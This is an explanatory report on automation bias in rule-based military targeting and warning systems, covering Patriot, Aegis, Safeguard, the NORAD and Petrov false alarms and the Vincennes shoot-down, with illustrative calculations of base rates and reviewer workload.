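# Automation bias and the failure of rule-based targeting systems beyond their design limits

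## Targeting rules, design limits and automation bias: the basic ideas

A rule-based targeting system classifies detected objects, and in some cases fires at them, using criteria that its designers and users set in advance. Typical criteria are speed, altitude, heading, the reply to a radio query, or a label in a database. Much of the public record on such systems comes from air defence, where jets and missiles leave people very little time to react. Two American systems dominate that record: Patriot, the Army's truck-mounted surface-to-air missile system, in service since the 1980s, and Aegis, its counterpart on Navy ships. Newer military software, such as the American system Maven, combines databases and a fixed workflow with machine learning, so it is not purely rule-based, but the people who supervise it have a similar job.

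Fixed targeting rules can work well when a battle resembles the one their designers expected. Outside those conditions, they can produce wrong answers that look the same as right ones. Militaries keep human operators partly to catch such answers, but operators often accept them. One explanation is automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Telling it apart from other explanations takes some knowledge of what the machine and the operator each do.

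### One contact, from radar to launch

The U.S. Army's air-defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess the result. In an invented example, an object is 45 kilometres from a Patriot battery and closing at 300 metres a second.

Detection means only that the radar has picked up something of possible military interest. The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and direction. Fixed rules can apply even at this stage. Aegis crews can switch on a "drop-track doctrine", which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe as preset criteria for removing false tracks, such as weather clutter, from the display. If the criteria remove a real track by mistake, the operator no longer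 has it on the screen to check.

The system then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar emissions) or another type of object. Suppose the rule for an anti-radiation missile has three conditions: a speed above 250 metres a second, a descending path, and a heading within five degrees of the radar. These thresholds are made up, but real rules use the same kind of data. A friendly pilot diving towards an airfield just behind the battery meets all three conditions. The rule includes no condition for where the object took off or whether a friendly flight is due.

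Identification is the separate judgement of whether the object is friendly or hostile. The system can use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct coded reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and a civilian aircraft may carry no military transponder at all. None of the IFF signals listed in *FM 44-46*, an Army manual that covers the shoulder-fired Stinger missile, means "hostile". Two beeps mean a positive friend, one beep a possible friend, many beeps an unknown aircraft, and no beep a malfunction.

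Someone still has to decide how to treat an unidentified contact, and that decision can itself become a rule. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that told Aegis crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not replied correctly. Such a rule is only as reliable as the transponders that send the replies. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing from that year, which conceded that too small a share of aircraft had been positively identified in exercises and tests in the region.

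By now the track has one of six identities, which the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists as friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. For a hostile track, the system works out what the object threatens and when it will arrive, and pairs it with a launcher. If the decision is to engage, the weapons control computer sends the launch command and steers the missile towards the target, according to another Army manual, *FM 44-100-2*.

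People can step in at several points along this path. Before the battle, they choose settings and operating modes. During it, they can assign or question an identity, consult headquarters or another radar, and withhold or halt fire. An operator can even abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir and critique by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. Two operators do much of this from consoles in a truck-mounted shelter, the battery's only manned station during an air battle. They may also need permission to open fire, since a commander further up the chain can hold that authority.

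### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The computer may do the same calculations in both modes, but an operator who freezes in semi-automatic mode may let an enemy missile through, while one who freezes in automatic mode may let the battery shoot down a friendly aircraft.

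Besides its engagement mode, Patriot has a separate setting for manual or automatic identification. A crew can therefore keep the firing decision while the computer identifies every track. In that configuration, the operator who presses the button authorises the shot but may have had no part in the identification it was based on. "Human in the loop", the usual phrase for semi-automatic control, covers both this arrangement and one in which the operator identifies the track personally.

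Even Hawley, who criticizes how the Army used automatic mode, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot, and that the details of a ballistic-missile engagement are too complex and fast for people to take part in directly. The objection is to what the mode leaves the crew to do. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-none, and operators had few "decision leverage points" where they could influence the engagement logic without taking over entirely.

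### Design limits

A system's design limits are the range of conditions for which its makers built and tested it. Four of them matter most for targeting.

**Target type.** Targeting rules sort objects into the categories their designers thought of. An object that fits none of them well may still meet the conditions for one and be labelled accordingly. Engineers call this brittleness, the tendency of fixed rules to fail abruptly on cases nobody foresaw. Hawley explains that such algorithms make black-and-white judgments and have little capacity for ambiguous situations, which operators must resolve "if they have the time and expertise".

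A design limit on the **number** of objects covers their mix as well as the total. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol was the kind needed against a heavy missile attack. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The protocol was poorly suited to so much friendly traffic, which amounted to more than 4,000 flights for every enemy missile engaged. The Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units deployed had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could occur.

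Software can become less accurate as it runs. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 Americans. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to a software problem in the weapons control computer (quoted in The Register, 2004). The problem caused a tracking error that grew the longer the computer ran.

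**Review time.** The hypothetical contact, 45 kilometres away, will arrive in 150 seconds. If the system needs 60 seconds to form and label the track, and any launch must come at least 40 seconds before arrival, the crew has 50 seconds to check the label. An object five times as fast would arrive in 30 seconds, leaving no time to check the label unless the radar detects the object much farther out.

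Those 50 seconds also apply only when there is a single track. Tempo is the number of targeting decisions a battle requires per unit of time, and review capacity is the number of outputs the available people can check properly in that time. Two operators who each need 90 seconds per track can check 80 tracks an hour. If the system produces 200, then 120 go through with a cursory look or none, however conscientious the operators are.

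A battle can pass one of these limits without any change on the display, where the label appears in the same form and place as before. *FM 3-01* mildly acknowledges the general problem. It says that automated aids let crews fight quickly "within the planned defense design and its branches and sequels", while replanning for an unexpected line of attack is slower.

### Automation bias and its opposite

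Researchers usually divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. A commission error is an action based on a wrong output.

Suppose a radar system alerts its crew only to objects above a certain speed, and a slow drone crosses the screen for four minutes on a straight line towards a fuel depot. The operator can see the track and has little else to do, but makes an omission error by doing nothing because no alert sounds. The earlier case of the diving pilot illustrates a commission error. The console labels the track an anti-radiation missile, but it also shows that the object is inside a corridor reserved for returning friendly aircraft and has been slowing down for some time, which is odd for a missile in a dive. The operator has 50 seconds to decide but fires after five.

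Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct automated advice. An operator who has seen the system mislabel two tracks that morning might treat a third as hostile even though the system has correctly marked it as a friend. Operators who trust the system too little can also supervise it too closely. Hawley describes operators who could lose the battle because they do not give the automation the latitude it needs in a mass attack.

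How much a crew should trust the system depends on how often its labels are right, and that depends on the battle. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile. In an attack by 50 missiles with 50 friendly aircraft nearby, only about one "missile" label in a thousand will be wrong. If there are instead 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, the same classifier will produce about four false "missile" labels for every true one, so roughly 80% will be wrong. (These rates are illustrative; Patriot's real error rate in 2003 was probably far lower.) A crew that learned to trust the classifier in the first battle and trusted it just as much in the second would be relying on it far more than its accuracy warranted.

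### Three ways a supervised system fails

When a wrong output leads to a wrong shot, or to no shot, at least three different things can have happened, so it is not enough to say that the human check failed.

A system operating outside its design limits may be wrong when the operator has no way of knowing it, which this report calls machine error. For example, a careful operator with plenty of time could reasonably fire if the diving pilot's transponder is dead, the display shows no safe corridor, and no other radar is in contact. The remedy is better rules, better sensors, or keeping the system out of battles it does not suit.

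In a case of overload, the evidence against the label is on the screen, but nobody has time to look at it because the object is too fast or nine other tracks need a decision in the same 50 seconds. Telling the crew to be more sceptical will not help much, but more people, fewer outputs or earlier detection might.

In the remaining case, deference, the operator has both the time and the evidence but accepts the output anyway. Only deference is automation bias in the strict sense.

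Published definitions are often looser. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the system's design treated its crews, defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance and links it to monitoring failures as well as poor decisions. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints, workload and stress can strengthen or weaken the bias, which is a good reason not to separate the three paths too sharply. An overloaded operator may learn to accept labels unread and keep doing so on a quiet day, when the cause is no longer overload but deference. Many real cases mix all three paths. It helps to ask whether the same operator, given another minute and no new information, would have caught the error. Investigators can rarely answer with confidence, because a log of button presses does not record what the operator was thinking.

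Operators may also defer to a system through no fault of their own. Hawley found that before 2003, the culture around Patriot taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. He traced their over-reliance to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and warned against blaming the operators too much. Someone who defers because an employer trained them to still shows automation bias as defined here, but trying to change that person's attitude would not address the cause.

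### Software that proposes and software that fires

Patriot's engagement computer is part of a weapon-control system because its output can be a launch command. A decision-support system only proposes or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. A Patriot battalion uses both. Its staff plan with what *FM 44-100-2* calls the Air and Missile Defense workstation, which can help them choose positions for radars and launchers. The launch command comes from the computer in the battery's control shelter.

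Software that generates lists of ground targets is a decision-support system. It has no automatic mode like Patriot's, because someone must approve a target and someone else usually carries out the strike. How much that protects against error depends on what the approval involves. Hawley concluded from Patriot that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The same reasoning applies to an official who approves every target on a list without examining it.

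The shortage of time also has a different cause. An incoming missile has to be intercepted before it hits, whereas a building on a target list will usually still be there tomorrow. If reviewers have only seconds for each building, the reason is more likely to be the tempo their commanders have chosen, or the number of targets the software has given them, than a physical limit.

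## 1960s to 1984: air-defence rules written for a limited battle

A systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the engagement algorithms for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles. This account rests on one conversation recalled many years later, but it is plausible because the two systems divided the work between computer and crew in much the same way. Safeguard's project history explains why its builders wanted people to do so little.

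### Safeguard's battle

Safeguard protected American Minuteman missile silos in North Dakota. One radar picked up incoming warheads at long range and another tracked them as they came closer. Computers then launched and steered nuclear-armed interceptors. Spartans were meant to meet the warheads above the atmosphere, and Sprints were meant to stop those that got through. The original plan allowed for up to 12 sites, but after the 1972 arms-control agreement with the Soviet Union the United States finished only one. It became fully operational on 28 September 1975, according to Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

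Once the battle started, people had few tasks. *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD SYSTEM*, part of Bell Laboratories' 1975 project history, describes man as "a controller rather than an operator". Someone in authority had to release the system, since its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, but no later step required human action. According to *Chapter 11. DATA PROCESSING SYSTEM*, officers had consoles for nuclear release, for monitoring the automatic operation, and for manual control if required. A crew could not have done the computer's job, because the radar needed new commands every few milliseconds.

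This was a reasonable design for that battle. Almost nothing friendly falls from space towards a missile field at the speed of a warhead, so an object's speed and path alone are good evidence of what it is. Mistakes also mattered less than usual because, as Hawley points out, Safeguard's designers had a nuclear war in mind, in which the tolerance for risk would be very high.

How likely an object must be to be hostile before firing makes sense depends on the damage each kind of mistake would do. Let F be the damage from firing at a harmless object, M the damage from letting a hostile one through, and p the probability that the object is hostile. Firing is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed warhead is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted interceptor, the threshold is about 0.1%, and it makes sense to shoot at almost anything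 suspicious. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting an enemy one through, the threshold is 50%. These ratios are invented, and Safeguard's programmers may never have written the problem down this way. But any rule for when to fire contains such a trade-off, and a rule suited to the warhead case would lead to firing far too readily in the aircraft case.

Safeguard's engineers also tested the system against the battle they expected. They split the site's computers into two parts, one running the battle software and the other generating false radar returns from a scripted attack. The final acceptance tests ran at "design-traffic" level, the load in the system's specification. *Chapter 4* concedes that the engineers could not test every threat environment exhaustively. That is true of any large system and may not have mattered much for Safeguard, but it matters more when someone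 reuses the system's logic in another one.

### The same logic in crowded air

Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, which it shares with friendly jets, enemy jets, helicopters and airliners. Hawley calls this region "more cluttered and ambiguous" than Safeguard's, with considerably more potential for mistakes in classification and identification. This is partly because gravity and drag largely determine a warhead's path, whereas a pilot can dive, turn back, slow down or fly home by an unplanned route. Friendly and enemy pilots also fly at similar speeds and heights, so criteria that distinguish a warhead from a satellite are much less useful for distinguishing friendly fighters from enemy ones. The rules were brittle in the lower atmosphere because cases that rule-writers could safely ignore at the edge of space were common there.

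Patriot's semi-automatic mode had a different origin. Hawley describes it as a modest step up in computer support from Hawk, the Army's previous missile system. Automatic mode was a much larger step.

In the late 1970s some people in the Army nevertheless wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way to operate Patriot. Hawley worked on development studies from then until the system was fielded in January 1984, and the early results supported not preferring automatic mode, at least for conventional aircraft. The Army accepted this at first, and when Patriot entered service it instructed units in its tactical guidance not to use automatic mode.

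Hawley gives two reasons for including the mode. It was available from Safeguard, and a mostly automated air defence might have been useful in some Cold War situations. He does not describe these situations, but an obvious example is a raid too large for a crew to handle target by target. A commander facing such a raid might well prefer a system that makes some terrible mistakes to one that lets most of the attackers through. Including the mode was therefore defensible, provided that units kept it for such an emergency.

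According to Hawley, the developers assumed that automation would remove many of the human-performance problems of earlier air-defence systems and reduce the need for training. They also knew that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but assumed that operators would compensate for this, which nobody checked in testing.

The 1984 guidance limited how units used the system, but the switch for automatic mode was still on the console, and the Army could reverse the guidance without changing the software. It did so in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

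*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that such problems usually originate in design, long before a military receives the system. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage. It also quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel that did badly in his user tests: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded the panel anyway, he recalled, because it had already spent the money. Automatic mode fits the article's argument only in part. Its designers took logic from the wrong kind of battle, but the Army knew by 1984 that the mode was unsuitable for ordinary air defence and told its units so. Different people later made the separate decision to rely on it.

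### What load does to a fixed rule

Besides unforeseen objects, high volume is also a source of error, and it can make a rule dangerous even if the rule's error rate never changes. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

A rule that mislabels one friendly track in 1,000 as hostile will make, on average, one error every 20 days if it handles 50 friendly tracks a day, and two errors a day if it handles 2,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n friendly tracks, or about 5% for 50 tracks and 86% for 2,000. Real errors are probably not independent, because whatever caused one, such as a faulty transponder or a return route that resembles an attack, is likely to cause another. Mistakes will therefore tend to come in clusters.

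Small trials often miss the errors that a rule like this makes. A test with 500 friendly tracks has a 61% chance of producing no errors. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tracks without a mistake. The quiet sector would take two months to supply that many and the busy one a day and a half, so an army could easily first learn its system's error rate in the battle the system was built for.

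Suppose the same classifier, with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms, now faces a base rate of one hostile track in 1,000. Among 100,000 tracks, the 100 hostile ones produce 99 alarms and the friendly ones about 100, so only about half of all alarms are real, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of tracks correctly. An operator who hears "99.9% accurate" could easily but wrongly conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real.

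A second sensor can fix most of this problem. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the crew acts only when both sensors raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, both sensors will still flag about 98 of the 100 hostile tracks, while the expected number of false alarms falls from 100 to 0.1. Roughly 99.9% of the remaining alarms are real. But if two displays draw on the same faulty software, their errors are not independent, and the second display adds no information because it repeats the first one's mistakes.

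If people have to check the alarms, the time they need becomes a separate limit. A reviewer who takes four minutes per case on average, for example, can clear 15 an hour, but delays become serious well before alarms arrive at that rate.

The simplest standard model of such a queue is M/M/1. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, λ, and that a single reviewer takes them in order at an average rate of μ. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The model also assumes that no case drops out and that the queue has been running long enough to reach a steady state. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then 1/(μ − λ), and the share of cases that take longer than a time t is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The results below are for a μ of 15 an hour and a deadline of 30 minutes.

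| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Share missing a 30-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes | 1% |
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 15 | 100% | grows without bound | approaches 100% |

Increasing the load from 12 cases an hour to 14, a rise of a sixth, triples the average delay because cases arrive in bunches. A reviewer who is idle at nine o'clock cannot save that time for the six cases that arrive together at twenty past. The closer the average load is to capacity, the less spare time there is to clear each bunch before the next one arrives.

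The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average times at 12 and 14 cases an hour would be 12 and 32 minutes instead of 20 and 60. A short battle might also end before the queue reached its long-run average. Average times would still rise steeply near full capacity. The percentages in the table do not depend on the time scale, so they also apply to a crew that takes four seconds per track, has a 30-second deadline, and faces 12 or 14 tracks a minute.

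The model does not account for reviewers hurrying, which real reviewers would certainly do. At 14 cases an hour, a reviewer who cuts the average check from four minutes to three can clear 20 an hour. The average delay falls from 60 minutes to 10, and the share of missed deadlines falls from 61% to 5%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on what reviewers did in the minute they cut, which a commander cannot learn by measuring only delays.

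The remaining alternative is to add more people. If a system produces 1,000 targets a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, the checking takes about 333 hours of work a day. That requires 14 reviewers working at all times, or 42 people in eight-hour shifts.

Even 14 reviewers would be too few, because they would be busy 99% of the time and a long queue would form. Keeping them busy no more than 80% of the time would take 18 on duty at once, or 54 over three shifts. A second, independent check of every target would double the work again. A large military could supply this many reviewers, but it would have to plan for them before the targets start arriving.

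### The alarm of November 1979

Crews who watched for a nuclear attack faced a base rate of zero, since the attack never came. In the United States the job belonged to NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers collected data from infrared satellites, which could detect the flames of a rocket motor, and from radars, which could track the missile itself. These warning systems could not fire anything, but their operators, like Patriot crews, had to decide whether to believe a label.

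Almost every warning was false or concerned something harmless. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine conferences among duty officers in 1979, and 78 more about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people. In one, a radar built to spot submarine-launched missiles picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a launch and impact report. Another was the alarm of 9 November 1979.

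That morning NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live system. The scenario was designed to be realistic, and the staff at NORAD did not immediately recognise it as false. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the response. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but showed no launches or missiles. This could not have happened in a real mass attack. In less than six minutes the conference had concluded that the alarm was false.

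Hart and Goldwater explain that some satellite and radar data went straight to the other command posts without passing through NORAD's computers. The false attack existed only in those computers, so the direct data provided an independent check, like the second sensor in the earlier calculation. If every post had seen only NORAD's processed version, all of them would have seen the same convincing raid.

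Six minutes was a narrow margin. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine could take far less. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that one American radar system of the 1960s could give three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the coast. After a different false alarm, about a supposed launch off Oregon, the White House military aide William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. In November 1979, the first doubts came early enough even for a submarine attack, but the formal verdict might have come too late.

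By then, at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that crews in the underground control centres of the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. *Machine Failing* says that the United States "initiated retaliation measures", but that is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, and the fighters and the command aircraft were precautions.

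The popular story that a technician loaded the wrong training tape is doubtful. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. By its account, software simulating an attack during a test of NORAD's computers moved into the live warning display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers had been unable to reproduce the failure. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) agrees that test data entered the live computers by accident. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test facility so that programmers no longer had to work on the live warning system. The computers also had too little capacity for their mission, and the GAO's auditors had found in 1978 that NORAD had put off 49 specific warning requirements for that reason.

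The date of the telephone call is also doubtful. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, and called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski was going to ring the president. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, because Hart and Goldwater put the start of that alarm at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, whereas Forden has the 1979 alarm starting shortly before 9 a.m.

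The June 1980 alarm was easier to recognise as false. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with 2s, so command posts saw reports of two missiles, then many more, then none. Within minutes, officers realised that the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, differed between posts, and had no support from the sensors. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out. Bomber crews still started their engines because the duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack. After the incident, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data.

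Brown took the November 1979 alarm as reassurance that the system allowed human judgement to override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater broadly agreed, but they noticed an "air of confusion" after the June alarm and asked whether the same officers could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was more sceptical. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, he thought officials might have been jumpier if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm, or if relations with Moscow had been worse. Both alarms show that people can catch a false output when they have independent evidence and a few minutes to look at it, but the alarms are weak evidence of what the same people would do without that information and time.

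### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983, when a computer algorithm reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to change the warning to "missile attack". Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the episode from interviews and memoirs because almost no documents are available.

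The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no sign of a launch. Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false.

Petrov later said he had several reasons besides the missing image. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in a tense year. The system was new, and he knew it produced false alarms. The reported attack was also too small. Forden quotes him as saying, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." In the terms of the base-rate example, Petrov started from a very low probability of war and judged the alarm too weak as evidence to raise it much.

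Petrov's reasoning was good, but it worked partly because the false alarm happened to show only a few missiles. The false attack of November 1979 had more than 200, and an officer who relied on his argument about numbers would have found it believable. American officers could check satellite warnings against radar within a minute, but Petrov could not, because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to see American missiles soon after launch. He had perhaps half an hour before the supposed missiles would land, and his superiors would have needed much of that time to make their own decision. He could be certain the alarm was false only after the time for impact had passed and nothing had happened.

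Sunlight caused the false alarm. Soviet engineers had chosen orbits from which the satellites viewed American missile fields at a glancing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. According to Forden, they did this partly to prevent reflections from clouds and snow from looking like launches. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the light reflected from high clouds, and the software mistook it for rocket flames. The system had entered service only in December 1982, so this may have been its first such alignment. The failure is a clear example of brittleness, because the engineers had anticipated the general problem and reduced it, but their design still failed in a rare case.

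Podvig concludes that the danger of nuclear war in the Petrov incident is "somewhat exaggerated". He thinks the warning had probably gone up the chain to the General Staff automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment. In the usual version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors, and Forden says he refused to pass it on. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and nobody has found evidence that it was preparing to act on this one. Even if it had acted, its most serious step would have been a "preliminary command", which allowed a later launch order to reach the missiles. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating.

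Forden is more worried, and suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched if the reflection had looked like hundreds of missiles. Podvig makes the stronger case about the procedures, which he describes in detail, but nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed them. If Podvig is right, Petrov's judgement helped, but a policy that did not require anyone to trust the computer gave more protection.

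Podvig also gives some credit to the poor quality of the equipment. Soviet operators knew that their warning systems were unreliable and treated strange outputs as probable malfunctions. They had often dealt with false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors, and command centres all the way up to the General Staff received warning of a missile attack from China. The army command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the projected impact. A few years earlier, a technical fault had sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others correctly decided that the order was a mistake, though the same habit of disbelief could have been a serious problem if the order had been real.

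## 1988 and 1991: the first combat failures of Aegis and Patriot

The officers who caught NORAD's false alarms had a few minutes to compare the warning with sensor data that contradicted it. On 3 July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, had much the same advantages. Their radar accurately tracked Iran Air Flight 655 as it climbed over the Strait of Hormuz, but they mistook it for a diving fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

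The main record of the case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's path second by second and many of the buttons operators pressed. It also had the crew's testimony, which did not match the tapes on what the aircraft had done.

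### Seven minutes over the strait

The Vincennes was already in a fight when the airliner took off. Iran and Iraq had been attacking ships in the Gulf for years, and the U.S. Navy was escorting tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the Navy told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes's helicopter reported fire from Iranian speedboats. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, describes the fire as a short burst ahead of the helicopter, probably a warning. Captain William Rogers pursued the boats into Iranian waters and opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time.

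Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The half-hour flight to Dubai left 27 minutes late. The distances and altitudes below come from Aegis's recorded data or match it.

| Time | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the airliner over the runway |
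| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends a first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports an F-14 fighter; a gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Rogers asks permission to fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Another ship, USS Sides, gives the last warning; reports of a descent begin late in this minute |
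| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turns the firing key five seconds later |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time focused on the boats. To bring a working gun to bear, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and relied on an officer beside him for the air picture. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

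The Vincennes was 47 miles from Bandar Abbas, so its crew had little of the time that Aegis was supposed to provide. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean. There, a crew would have half an hour to respond to an aircraft first detected 200 miles away and flying at 380 knots.

The crew's training had a similar gap. In May, the Vincennes crew had practised against 17 attacking aircraft in the Philippines, with ordinary air traffic nearby. They sorted friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, the encrypted IFF signal that friendly military aircraft send. Airliners don't send Mode IV, so the exercise gave the crew little practice at telling an airliner from an enemy aircraft, which they had to do in July.

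### How the airliner became a fighter

The report that the aircraft was an F-14 began with the identification supervisor, whose IFF console had shown Mode II code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 never sent that code. It was transmitting 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use.

According to Fogarty, the console accepted replies only from a selected region of space, its range gate, which did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner's track at takeoff and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on the screen, but the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas, where a parked military aircraft could have answered the query. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. Aegis's central computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never attached a Mode II code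 to the airliner. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow the selected track.

A sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight, which Cox attributes partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the late departure. One officer told Rogers that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged the remark, but nobody followed it up.

The contact was labelled "unknown assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14, because the task force's orders required ships to give that label to every track originating in Iran. This was also a fixed targeting rule, although people applied it rather than software. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the F-14 mistake had therefore made little difference, since Rogers would have had to treat an assumed enemy the same way. If Crowe was right, the rule did more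 harm than the stray IFF code. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and the rule gave all of them a hostile label at take-off. Crist ordered his staff to correct the rule.

Rogers also counted the pilot's silence against him, though it was weak evidence. The Navy briefed ships arriving in the Gulf that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft" on the military distress frequency. If a fighter and an airliner are equally likely to ignore a call, silence does not help tell them apart. Calls on the civil distress frequency were more useful in principle, but the pilot was busy with the climb and had two control centres to talk to, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to that frequency. Even if he was, it was not clear which aircraft the warnings were meant for.

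### What Aegis indicated

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, though some later accounts say it did. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was still left to human judgement.

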